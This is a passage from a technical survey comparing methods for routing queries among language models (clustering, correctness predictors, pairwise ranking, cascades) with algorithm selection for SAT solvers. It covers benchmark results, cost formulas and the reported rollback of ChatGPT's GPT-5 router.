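A clustering router forms sub-classes in advance by grouping training queries, usually with the k-means algorithm, instead of using labels. K-means assigns each query to the closest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its queries, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The designer then finds which model did best in each cluster, and the router sends each new query to the best model for the cluster with the nearest centre.

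A learned correctness predictor estimates, for every model, the probability p that it will answer the query correctly. Training adjusts the predictor to minimise the total of

loss = −log p if the model was right, −log(1 − p) if it was wrong

If a model was right, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The router picks the model with the highest predicted probability of being right, sometimes after a deduction for price.

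Pairwise ranking needs only comparisons between two models' answers, such as people's votes for the better one. The router learns a score s for each model on each query, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A model that scores 1 point higher than another beats it 73% of the time. The router sends the query to the model with the highest score.

RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2024) used people's votes between model answers to learn when a query needs a strong model instead of a weak one. RouterBench (Hu and colleagues, 2024) published more than 400,000 recorded outcomes from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, so that researchers could test a router by looking up results, as ASlib allows for solver selection.

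### Different methods, nearly the same score

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods under identical conditions, with six encoders and five benchmarks. They built one of the benchmarks, Nine-by-30k, from 57 datasets and nine models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the encoders, for one method of each type. The oracle's scores are approximate, calculated from the distances the paper reports.

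| | RouterBench | Nine-by-30k | EmbedLLM | R2-Bench | CARROT/SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the pool | 11 | 9 | 112 | 10 | 13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.39 | 68.36 | 67.16 | 82.08 | 86.78 |
| Clustering | 80.35 | 68.38 | 66.67 | 81.87 | 86.64 |
| Correctness predictor | 80.29 | 67.98 | 66.51 | 81.38 | 86.12 |
| Pairwise ranking | 80.31 | 67.95 | 66.38 | 81.56 | 86.32 |
| Best of the 21 methods | 80.39 | 68.38 | 67.51 | 82.12 | 86.85 |
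| Oracle | 91.7 | 82.7 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |

The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The top methods were similarly close when they subtracted a charge for cost. Even the best combination of method and encoder was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. They describe nearest neighbours as one of the two best methods on every benchmark, but by their averages it was third on Nine-by-30k, 0.02 points behind two tied methods.

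On some benchmarks, routers plateau barely above the best single model. On RouterBench, two methods scored exactly 80.27% with at least three different encoders, as they would if they sent every query to the same model. If that is the best single model's score, the best router gained 0.12 points and the remaining gap is 0.99 points. On Nine-by-30k, the same reasoning gives 67.34% for the best single model and a remaining gap of 0.93 points.

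### The queries that few models can answer

Lu and colleagues think that routers plateau because they learn which models are good in general rather than which one will correctly answer a particular query. To test this, they called a query hard if only a few models in the pool answered it correctly (at most three of the nine on Nine-by-30k).

Hard queries made up 14% of that benchmark but accounted for 65% of the distance between the routers and the oracle. Across the five benchmarks, they accounted for 53 to 81% of it, and routers chose a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on them as on easy ones. This is partly due to the definition, because any method is more likely to pick wrongly when few models are right. Better evidence of poor routing is that the routers picked almost the same mix of models for hard queries as for all queries. They chose the strongest model far more often than any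 other, although the correct answers to hard queries came from many different models. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours was right on 34% of hard queries. A random pick would be right on 33% of those that three models can answer, and on fewer of the rest.

Routers with similar scores can make different choices. Pairs of routers disagreed on up to 70% of queries, but their accuracies typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points because one router's wins over the other nearly cancelled its losses. This happens when two methods choose between similar models without knowing which will succeed.

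Learned routers also ranked the models no better than nearest neighbours did. Lu and colleagues took every pair of models in which one answered a query correctly and the other didn't, and measured how often a router gave the correct one the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours reached 66.5%, and eleven other routers scored between 63.7% and 66.7%.

The team gained 1.24 points from a larger training set, larger encoders and fine-tuning, mostly from the extra data and the fine-tuning. Increasing the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries added 0.47 points by itself, fine-tuning the encoder for routing added 0.42 by itself, and the two together added 1.19. A larger encoder added almost nothing. Nearest neighbours, which has no encoder to fine-tune, gained 0.49 points from the extra data and a larger encoder. It ended level with the average of the eight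 fine-tuned routers, more than 13 points below the oracle.

### Is the distance to the oracle real?

Part of the oracle's lead over the best router may be noise, because an oracle gets credit for lucky answers. To check, Lu and colleagues ran each of the nine models ten times on the 5,000 test queries of Nine-by-30k and counted a model as correct on a query if it was right in most runs. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left 93% of its lead.

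This rules out one-off luck as the main cause, but a model can still answer a query correctly in most of ten runs by luck. If nine models each had an independent 40% chance of answering correctly on each run, at least one of them would be right in most of its ten runs about 80% of the time, although no router could score more than 40%.

The scoring probably adds more to the oracle's lead. About two thirds of the test queries are reading comprehension and general question answering, where the best router was 15.6 points below the oracle, compared with 6.5 in maths. On many of these tasks, an answer's score depends on how many words it shares with a reference answer. The oracle gains whenever a model happens to match the reference's wording, and repeated runs don't remove this advantage if the model words its answer the same way each time. Lu and colleagues kept partial credit in their main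 scores, so the 14 points on this benchmark overstate what a perfect router could deliver to a user.

### Routers that recognise the type of task

*LLMRouterBench* gives a clearer idea of what routers learn, because it also reports the best model for each dataset. The averages below are for its pool of 20 small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on 15 datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Remaining gap |
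|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79 | 1.81 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 | 1.28 |
| Best single model, Qwen3-8B | 68.01 | 1 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 | 0.90 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 | 0.86 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 | 0.84 |
| Avengers, a clustering router | 71.94 | 0.83 |
| Best choice per dataset | 73.10 | 0.78 |
| Oracle | 91.64 | 0 |

MODEL-SAT trains about 14 billion parameters but does no better than Avengers, which groups queries into 64 clusters and trains no neural network. Neither matches a fixed table that assigns one model to each dataset, but the table uses the dataset label of each query. Avengers has to infer the dataset from the text, and it still gains 3.93 of the 5.09 points available from choosing a model by dataset. Replacing its 7-billion-parameter encoder with one of 23 million parameters lowered its score by less than a point, which makes sense if the encoder only has to distinguish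 maths from code.

Routers occasionally beat the best single model on a dataset. On a set of logic problems, Avengers scored 61.5% and the best single model 58.3%. The largest such gain came with a second pool of 13 large models on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests graded by an AI judge. GraphRouter scored 86.3% there and the best single model 77.2%. So routers can sometimes use differences between inputs within a dataset, but these gains nearly disappear in the average scores.

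In that second pool, GPT-5 was the best single model, with 65.96%. The best router reached 68.58%, and choosing the best model for each dataset scored 69.16%. Some routers did much worse than GPT-5. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, has an automatic router that averaged 49.67% on nine of the ten datasets, where GPT-5 averaged about 65.6%, even though the router's pool included GPT-5. These results date from around the end of 2025, and newer models have replaced most of the pool.

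Clustering remains an active line of work. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, a different team from the one behind *The Routing Plateau*, used clusters to improve a router's training data. When several models answer a training query correctly, the query does not show which one to prefer, and a router that learns from an arbitrary winner picks up noise. Their method is as follows:

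1. Cluster the training queries by their embeddings.
2. Count how many queries each model answers correctly in each cluster.
3. For each query, give a weight of zero to the models that got it wrong, and divide the weight among the rest according to their counts in the cluster.
4. Train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict these weights from the query's text.

The router then sends a new query to the model with the highest predicted weight. A model that is right by luck on one query gets little weight unless it also does well on similar ones. The weight of model k is e^(U_k) divided by the sum of these terms over all models that got the query right, where U_k is the number of correct answers model k has in the cluster. Taken literally, this formula gives nearly all the weight to the model with the highest count. If two models got the query right, one with 80 correct answers in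 the cluster would get 99.3% of the weight and one with 75 would get 0.7%.

With five models and seven datasets, the router averaged 79.79%. The best single model scored 77.23%, choosing the best model for each dataset scored 78.82%, and the oracle scored 90.00%, so 80% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle remained. Almost all of the router's 0.97-point lead over choosing the best model for each dataset came from two sets of maths problems, where it gained 4.5 and 3.4 points. It lost 2 points on AIME, a set of harder competition problems.

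A plain clustering router averaged 63.39% in the same test, about a point below random choice. On AIME it scored 23.6%, close to the 23.5% of a general 7-billion-parameter model, while two others in the pool scored over 67%. Its clusters probably grouped the competition problems with easier maths. Avengers did well with the same basic method, so a clustering router's performance depends heavily on how it groups the inputs.

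Lu, Ji and colleagues also varied the number of models in the pool. Their router averaged 85.00% with nine models, but adding a much weaker tenth model lowered this to 83.40%. SATzilla's portfolios had the same weakness.

Gains of a point or two are hard to establish. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* calculated how much the best of eleven policies gains over the best single model, correcting for having picked that policy after seeing the scores. On all four benchmarks, with 200 to 300 questions each, the range of plausible gains started at zero. The same calculation showed that none of the eleven policies achieved the oracle's full lead.

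### A fixed table instead of a router

If routers mostly recognise the type of task, a lookup table may be enough when the type is already known. Before scoring the 14 models, Lee decided to build a router only if the oracle beat the best single model by at least 5 points. The oracle led by 9.9 points, or 29 questions, but a lookup table by task type recovered 21 of them, and a table that also distinguished Korean, English and Hindi recovered 23. Seven of the eight questions that the first table missed were coding problems. Lee concluded that a router wasn't worth building for the six questions that the second table missed.

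The table that Lee adopted has 21 cells, one for each combination of task type and language, with 14 questions in each. Each cell generally gets the model with the most questions right in both runs. If the best model led a cheaper one by only a single question, and that lead did not appear in both runs, the cell gets the cheaper model. Choosing purely on accuracy would have scored 268.

| Policy | Questions right in both runs | Cost per run |
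|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, the best single model | 245 | $7.69 |
| Adopted table | 262 | $3.33 |
| Same rule, with all coding sent to Grok 4.3 | 259 | $0.51 |

The third policy looks like the best value. The adopted table costs more than six times as much and produces three more correct answers. Of its cost, 88% comes from one cell, Korean coding problems, where it uses Claude Fable 5.

The accuracy figures are too optimistic because Lee chose and scored the tables on the same questions. If 14 models each had an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly in a cell of 14 questions, the best of them would get about 98% of the cell right on average. A table that picked the best model in each cell would still be right only 85% of the time on new questions. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the true bias is smaller than in this example. Lee didn't hold any questions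 back for testing because half a cell would be only seven questions.

The questions for each task type also came from a single source, so the table may have learned which model suits a particular dataset, and a different set of coding problems might favour another model. When Lee repeated the whole experiment, 5.37% of the individual results changed, so small differences mean little. The 17-question lead over Claude Opus 5 is 5.8% of the questions, only slightly more than that. It is even less certain which single model is best, because ten reasonable ways of scoring produced five different winners.

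### Why the studies disagree about sub-classes

Lee found that 72% of the gap lies between sub-classes, and *LLMRouterBench* found 22%. The table adds the second pool from *LLMRouterBench* and the five models from *Breaking the Tie*. Scores are percentages.

| Study and pool | Best single model | Best choice per sub-class | Oracle | Share of the gap between sub-classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 14 commercial models | 83.3 | 90.5 | 93.2 | 72% |
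| *LLMRouterBench*, 20 small models | 68.0 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 22% |
| *LLMRouterBench*, 13 large models | 66.0 | 69.2 | 85.7 | 16% |
| *Breaking the Tie*, 5 models | 77.2 | 78.8 | 90.0 | 12% |

The strength of the models can't be the main reason, because the share is low for large models too. How much room the tasks leave for improvement matters more. Several of Lee's task types, such as grade-school maths and extracting data from short documents, are easy for today's best models, so one well-chosen model gets nearly everything right and a finer choice can improve little. Coding was the exception and accounted for most of the leftover questions. *LLMRouterBench* deliberately left out datasets that its large models already answered almost perfectly, so more questions remained that some other model could get right.

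Luck raises the oracle's score, which enlarges the part of the gap that lies within sub-classes. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the best small model scored 59% and the oracle 97%, far above what 20 models of this size could probably score between them without lucky guesses. GPQA and two emotion-recognition tests, where a model picks from a short list, account for 38% of the total gap between the best choice per dataset and the oracle. Lee's two-run rule removes some of this luck. Without the rule, the share between task types falls from 72% to 61%.

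Small samples have the opposite effect and enlarge the part between sub-classes. Lee had 42 questions per task type and 14 models to choose from, so some of the chosen models scored highest by chance. The table in *LLMRouterBench* also uses hindsight, but most of its datasets have a hundred or more test questions.

Lee's 72% is therefore probably too high for new questions, and the 12 to 22% in the other rows is probably too low. The right figure also depends on the mix of tasks, so neither can be used for another application. The scores of real routers are more useful than either share for deciding whether to build one. Real routers recover most of the gain between sub-classes and little of the rest.

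Researchers could settle most of the disagreement with one experiment. They would run every model on each question many times, to remove most of the luck from the oracle's score, and use several hundred questions per task type. With 400 questions, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 2 points, compared with about 6 for Lee's 42. They would choose the table on half of the questions and score it on the other half. They would also need at least two sources for each task type, choosing the table on one and testing it on the other, to show whether the type of task or the dataset matters.

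Such an experiment would still not show how much a perfect router could gain from the text of a query. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* points out that a router's failure shows only that this router did not find useful information in the query. The paper calculates a limit for a feature such as the task type, but the same can't be done for the text itself, because nobody can list all possible queries.

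### Why choosing a solver is easier

Solver selection works much better than language-model routing. Kerschke and colleagues put the remaining gap for leading solver selectors between 0.04 and 0.75, whereas the best routers above leave gaps of 0.80 to 0.99.

Solvers' running times differ far more than models' success rates. If one solver needs 1 second for a formula and another needs 1,000, a selector that misjudges both times by a factor of five still ranks them correctly. If one model has a 70% chance of answering a query correctly and another has a 60% chance, underestimating the first by 6 points and overestimating the second by 6 reverses the ranking. Even choosing the better model raises the chance of a correct answer by only 10 points.

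A running time also carries more information than a right or wrong answer. One run shows whether a solver took a second or an hour on a formula, but one correct answer barely distinguishes a model with a 70% chance of being right from one with a 60% chance. Even with 100 similar queries, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two such models is about 7 points if their errors are independent. A router can average over more queries, and Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours with their largest training set, but the added queries are less and less like the new one. The average then mostly shows which models are good at that general kind of task.

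The features of a formula are also more closely related to its difficulty than the features of a query are. SATzilla measures the formula's structure and briefly runs a solver to see how fast it progresses. An embedding mainly captures what a query is about, and doesn't show whether a particular model learned the relevant fact in training or will make a mistake partway through a proof. Solvers also use different methods, such as tree search and local search, so a visible property of the formula can favour one kind of solver. Language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so their differences on a single query are harder to link to its wording.

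Solver selectors lose their advantage when the features are no longer informative, as on the unfamiliar industrial formulas where the best single solver beat every selector. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers could imitate SATzilla's brief trial runs by letting a model begin its answer and using that partial attempt to decide which model should finish.

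## What choosing costs, and when to try several options

The short trial runs behind SATzilla's features take time, and a selector has to save more time than it uses. Selection requires computing features, running the selector, collecting training data and keeping the portfolio up to date, and the selector can still choose wrongly. The alternative is to try several options, one after another or all at once, which requires extra runs.

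### The costs in SAT solving

Three one-second probes, two with local search and one with tree search, usually take up most of SATzilla's feature time. Xu and colleagues measured an average feature time of 3.01 seconds for random formulas, 4.22 for handmade ones and 14.4 for industrial ones. Some industrial formulas would have needed up to 1,200 seconds, the solvers' own time limit, so the team stopped the computation after 60 seconds. About 19% of industrial formulas reached this cutoff, and SATzilla had to run its backup solver on them. If the average counts each of them as 60 seconds, they account for 11.4 of the 14.4 seconds, and the other industrial formulas averaged less than 4 seconds. About four fifths of the feature time on industrial formulas would then have produced no usable features.

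Running the selector takes almost no time, because each prediction is a weighted sum, but wrong choices waste far more. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* (Kashgarani and Kotthoff, 2021) tested selectors on 381 formulas and 39 solvers from the 2018 SAT Competition, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds. The better selector lost an average of 380 seconds per formula compared with the oracle, while the best single solver lost 1,007.

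To get training data, Kashgarani and Kotthoff ran every solver on each of 381 formulas, for a total of 14,859 runs. Of these, 6,982 hit the time limit, using about 404 days of processor time. Each new solver would add 381 runs. They left out 19 formulas whose features they could not compute within two hours, so their results omit the cases where selection would have taken the longest.

### Solving the easy instances first

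SATzilla briefly runs pre-solvers before computing any features, so the many formulas they solve skip the feature stage. In five seconds, March_dl04 solved 47.8% of the random formulas, 47.7% of the handmade ones and 43.4% of the mixed set. SAPS, a local search solver, then ran for two seconds and solved 28.8% of the remaining random formulas, so about 63% of random formulas never reached the feature stage. It solved only 5.3% of the remaining handmade formulas. For industrial formulas, SATzilla instead ran Rsat for two seconds, which solved 32%.

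A pre-solver that runs for t seconds and solves a share a of the instances adds (1 − a) × t seconds to the average, because the unsolved instances still need the full procedure. On random formulas, March_dl04 adds 2.6 seconds and saves only about 1.4 seconds of feature computation. The rest of its benefit must come from the main solving stage, where SATzilla can no longer choose badly for a formula that March_dl04 has solved. On industrial formulas, Rsat adds 1.4 seconds and saves up to 4.6 seconds of feature computation.

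The choice of pre-solver also changes which formulas remain for training the models. For their later versions, Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the manual choice with a search over 288 combinations of two pre-solvers, their time limits and their order. They built and tested a complete portfolio for each combination, so training took much more computation, but the time spent on a new formula did not increase.

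### Running several solvers at once

Running every solver on its own machine would match the oracle, but it would take 39 machines. Running them all on one machine takes less hardware, but the solvers compete for memory and for the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. Kashgarani and Kotthoff measured this competition on a machine with 32 processor cores. They say earlier studies had ignored it by calculating parallel results from solo runs.

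| Method | PAR10 (s) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, running one solver alone | 9,256 | 0 |
| Selector, running one solver alone | 12,588 | 0.40 |
| 10 solvers at once | 13,062 | 0.46 |
| 20 solvers at once | 17,099 | 0.94 |
| Best single solver, alone | 17,586 | 1 |
| 30 solvers at once | 19,970 | 1.29 |
| 32 solvers at once | 21,674 | 1.49 |

Running solvers on all 32 cores was worse than running the best single solver alone. The solvers slowed one another so much that the share of runs reaching the time limit rose from 47% to 85.6%. The parallel figures are also a best case, because they assume that the fastest of the 39 solvers is always among those running. But the selector's lead over ten parallel solvers is small, and a second selector was ahead by less than 1%.

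A compromise is to run only the most promising solvers. In *Automatic Parallel Portfolio Selection* (2023), Kashgarani and Kotthoff predicted each solver's running time and the uncertainty of that prediction, which together define a bell curve. They ran the solver with the lowest predicted time and every solver whose curve overlapped its curve by more than a set threshold. Two solvers with predictions of 1,000 and 1,200 seconds and a standard deviation of 400 seconds overlap by 80%, so a threshold of 55% would include both and a threshold of 82% only the one predicted to be faster. The table gives the remaining gap, calculated from PAR10 scores they measured with the solvers actually running side by side.

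| Instances | One selected solver | Ten with the lowest predictions | Subset chosen by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, 2018 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| MaxSAT, 2019 (seven solvers) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Industrial SAT, 2011 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| SAT Competition 2016 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SAT Competition 2018 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Parallel runs won easily on three of the five sets. Kashgarani and Kotthoff describe their subset method as the best on every set and measure, but on the 2018 SAT formulas the single selected solver had the better PAR10 score. The subset method still had the shorter average running time there, at 1,518 seconds against 1,615.

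These results measure how long the user waits, not how much computing the solvers use. On the industrial formulas, the subset cut the average wait by 19% but ran about nine solvers at a time, so it used roughly seven times as much processor time. Parallel runs therefore make sense when one urgent instance has a machine to itself, up to about ten solvers run at once, and predictions are too uncertain to identify the fastest solver. Someone with thousands of formulas would usually do better to select one solver for each and use the other cores for other formulas.

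Racing the candidates on a small part of the instance avoids both the training data and most of the parallel runs. Palmieri, Régin and Schaus (2016), in *Parallel Strategies Selection*, did this in constraint programming. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the instance into thousands of subproblems and draw about 30 at random.
2. Run all the search strategies on each of these in parallel, and stop any strategy that takes more than twice as long as the fastest.
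3. Eliminate the strategies that a statistical test shows to be slower than the best one.
4. Use the winner for all the remaining subproblems.

With four strategies and a sample of 1% of the work, the race takes at most about 7% of the time the best strategy needs for the whole instance, not counting a few reruns. Palmieri and colleagues report that the method nearly always found the best strategy and beat running the strategies in parallel from start to finish. The method works only if the instance splits into similar subproblems.

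### The best solution by a deadline

When every solver returns some solution and the goal is to find the best one within a fixed time, computing features takes away time the solver could have spent improving its solution. This matters more under short limits, because three seconds is 30% of a ten-second limit but 0.5% of a ten-minute one, and most solvers improve their solutions quickly at first and slowly later. A wrong choice usually leads to a somewhat worse solution instead of a failure. Comparing the results of several solvers is also easy, because a program can keep the best one, such as the shortest tour in a routing problem.

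In an invented example, three solvers each suit a third of the instances. On an instance that suits it, a solver comes within 4% of the optimum after 20 seconds and within 3% after 60. On any other instance it stays 8% above the optimum. With a 60-second limit, running all three for 20 seconds each always gives 4%. A selector that picks correctly with probability q averages 3q + 8(1 − q) percent above the optimum, so it must be right more than 80% of the time to beat running all three. With a ten-minute limit, if the right solver reaches 2.8% after 200 seconds and 2.7% after 600, the selector must be right more than 98% of the time. A long limit therefore favours running all the solvers if they soon stop improving. If the right solver kept improving steadily, giving it only a third of the time would lose too much.

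### Cascades of language models

A cascade sends a query to a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one only if the answer looks inadequate. This is pre-solving with language models, except that in SATzilla it is clear when a pre-solver has succeeded, whereas a cascade relies on an estimate of whether an answer is right.

Let the cheap model cost c₁ per query and the strong model c₂, and let a be the share of queries for which the cascade accepts the cheap answer. Every query pays for the cheap model, and the rest also pay for the strong one, so the average cost is

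c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂

Always using the strong model costs c₂. The cascade is cheaper if c₁ + c₂ − a × c₂ < c₂, which simplifies to

c₁ < a × c₂

The table applies this to three cheap models. Costs are percentages of the strong model's cost.

| Cost of the cheap model | Share it must answer to break even | Cascade's cost if it answers 50% | Cascade's cost if it answers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 51% | 21% |
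| 10% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 110% | 80% |

Even if a cascade's first model is nearly free, the percentage saved can't exceed the percentage of inputs on which the cascade accepts that model's answer. Checking the answer can also be expensive. Agreement-based methods ask for several cheap answers and accept them only if they agree. If each of five answers costs 10% as much as the strong model's, together they cost 50% as much, so the cascade saves money only if it accepts the cheap answers on more than half of inputs.

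The rule so far ignores accuracy. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent, the strong one costs 10 cents, and the cascade accepts 60% of the cheap answers. It saves 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 cents per query. Suppose also that, among the accepted answers, 10% are wrong where the strong model would have been right, and 2% are right where it would have been wrong. The cascade then loses 0.6 × (10% − 2%) = 4.8 correct answers per 100 queries, and saves $5. It is the better choice only if a correct answer is worth less than about $1.04. In general, with v for the value of a correct answer and L for the net share of correct answers lost, a cascade pays when

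a × c₂ − c₁ > v × L

FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, popularized cascades. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) credits it with cutting costs by up to 98%. By the formula above, a two-model cascade can save 98% only if it passes at most 2% of queries to the strong model, so savings this large require very easy queries and a very large price difference between the models. *Pay for Hints* notes that cascades work poorly under strict budgets, because small models often fail on complex tasks and each failure triggers a full run of the large model.

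### Deciding when to escalate

A router needs a good prediction of how a model will do, while a cascade needs a good judgement of an answer that already exists. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, combined the two in a method they call cascade routing, which can start with any model, skip models and stop at any point. At each step it considers every set of models that includes those it has already run, and picks the set with the highest value of

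expected quality of the set's best answer − λ × total cost of the set

If that set contains new models, the method runs the cheapest of them. Otherwise it stops. Suppose a cheap model has answered with an estimated 30% chance of being right, and adding a strong model would raise the expected quality to 0.6 for a further cost of 2. The money already spent is the same either way, so the method continues if the gain of 0.3 is greater than 2λ, or equivalently if λ is below 0.15.

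Dekoninck and colleagues tested this in settings that differ in how much information the method has. The scores are quality in per cent, averaged over budgets from the cost of the cheapest model to that of the most expensive. The baseline only mixes single models to match each budget.

| Method | Fixing software issues | Maths and code | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of single models | 40.5 | 45.2 | 74.3 |
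| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Ordinary cascade | 38.5 | 47.0 | 74.8 |
| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 | 75.5 |

For software issues, the benchmark's own tests checked each attempted fix, so the method could always use the results to decide whether to stop. A developer who has to write the tests first would gain less. The ordinary cascade still did badly because it kept going after each failed test, and so ran every model on issues that none could fix. For maths and code, the method was given the benchmark each question came from and could use models specialised in one or the other, so routing alone was enough. On the multiple-choice questions, it had only the models' own word probabilities to go by, and no approach gained much more than a point.

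In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades with nine realistic confidence scores, eight models and five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. This is partly due to overfitting, since longer cascades looked better on the queries used to set them up. But even when Bouchard chose and scored the cascades on the same queries, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

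Bouchard also derived how much a confidence score is worth. For a score, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the cheap and the strong model. Averaged over all possible shares of escalated queries, the accuracy gain over escalating at random is

p₁(1 − p₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

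AUROC₁ measures how well the score predicts whether the cheap model is right, and AUROC₂ measures how well it predicts whether the strong model is right. If the cheap model is 70% accurate, the strong model is 90% accurate and AUROC₁ is 0.8, the gain is 5.4 points when AUROC₂ is 0.6 but only 2.7 points when it is 0.9. With an AUROC₂ of 0.9, the score mostly reflects how hard the query is, so the cascade spends money on queries that the strong model also gets wrong.

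Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores. When a score with an AUROC of 0.9 reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the score reflected shared difficulty as strongly as possible, the gain disappeared at the same AUROC. The real scores had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80 in the first stage.

If a program can recognise a correct answer, running the same strong model a second time can replace escalation, but repeated runs do not make up for a weak model. In Teng-Ruei Chen's November 2026 study of MATH-500, Llama-3.3-70B reached only 91.0% after 30 attempts.

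### Answers that do not end

The cost rule uses average prices, which a few very long answers can distort. Chen allowed the models up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Only 31 of 45,000 answers reached that limit, and 25 of those ended with the same text repeated until the cutoff.

A model looks back at all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so part of the computing grows with the square of the answer's length. By this measure, the capped answers took 11.4% of the computing for Nemotron Nano, 12.8% for Nemotron Super and 60.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, whose other answers were short. These are rough estimates, not measured computing times, and the figure for Nano is too high because part of its design avoids this quadratic growth. When Chen timed the runs, Llama-3.3-70B finished 14,989 of its 15,000 answers in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took another 40 minutes, more than half of the run. Chen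 had to drop a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, because after three hours it had finished less than a third of its answers and was completing about one a minute.

Cutting the existing answers off at a tighter limit of 32,768 tokens would have lost only two correct answers from Nano, five from Super and none from Llama. Length is also a warning sign that takes almost no computation to measure. Nano's wrong answers had a median length of 9,924 tokens, and its correct ones 1,833. Length alone separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the scores in Bouchard's cascades, though on a different benchmark and with different models. A cascade could stop the first model once its answer grows unusually long, but Chen did not test such a rule. Long answers may also come from hard problems that the next model would fail too.

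### The router in ChatGPT

The best-known product router came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users no longer needed to choose the "right" model. Its *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on users' switches between models, their preferences between answers and measured correctness. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. OpenAI said it planned to merge these abilities into a single model.

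The launch went badly. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had expected one new model rather than a set of stronger and weaker ones, and that many critics blamed the router for disappointing answers.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan to the reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported from the company's release notes. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching. The release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gives the reason as "to maximise choice". Press accounts give other reasons. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, reports that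 automatic switching had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, while the number of daily users suffered because people preferred quick answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* credits the original report to WIRED.

If these figures are right, the router saved money only compared with sending every message to the strong model, which free users had rarely used. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, and the share of messages going to the reasoning model rises from 1% to 7%, the average cost per message rises by about half. OpenAI would have had to earn that back by making users happier, and the reported drop in daily users suggests that it did not.

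### Delay, caches and replaced models

A cascade's delay follows the same rule as its price. If the cheap model takes 2 seconds, the strong one takes 20, and the cascade accepts 60% of the cheap answers, the average wait falls from 20 seconds to 10. But users wait 22 seconds for the other 40% of answers. A cascade also cannot show the cheap answer while the model is writing it without sometimes having to withdraw it. Starting both models at once removes the extra wait, but the operator pays for at least part of a strong answer to every query.

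Switching models in the middle of a conversation adds a cost that single-question benchmarks don't measure. A model has to process the whole conversation before each reply. Providers store the results of that processing and charge less for reusing them, but one model cannot use another's stored results. Suppose a strong model charges $5 per million tokens of input, a cheap one charges $1, and both charge a tenth of that for stored text. In a conversation of 50,000 tokens, processing the stored text for the next reply costs 2.5 cents with the strong model. Switching to the cheap model doubles that to 5 cents because it has no stored results to reuse. Counting only input costs, the switch saves money from the third message onwards, when the cheap model has cost 6 cents in total and the strong one would have cost 7.5. A router that switches models at every message could therefore cost more than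 always using the strong model, and the extra cost is lowest if it chooses at the start.

Finally, the selection method has to be updated when the models change. ChatGPT's default for free users was GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025. By May 2026 it was GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for only three more months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A router needs each new model's results on its training queries. At one cent per answer, running a model on the 302,371 queries in Lu and colleagues' larger training set would cost about $3,000, plus grading. A nearest-neighbour router can use the new results immediately, while a learned router needs retraining. A two-model cascade has only one threshold, but it must be reset because the same confidence score can mean something different for a new model.

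## Choosing scaffolds and training specialist models

An operator can build a portfolio from a single model by varying its prompt, its tools, whether it reasons before answering, or the control loop that determines its next step. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen data, can also turn one model into several versions. Each configuration or version is a solver in Rice's sense, so the same four conditions determine whether choosing among them is worthwhile.

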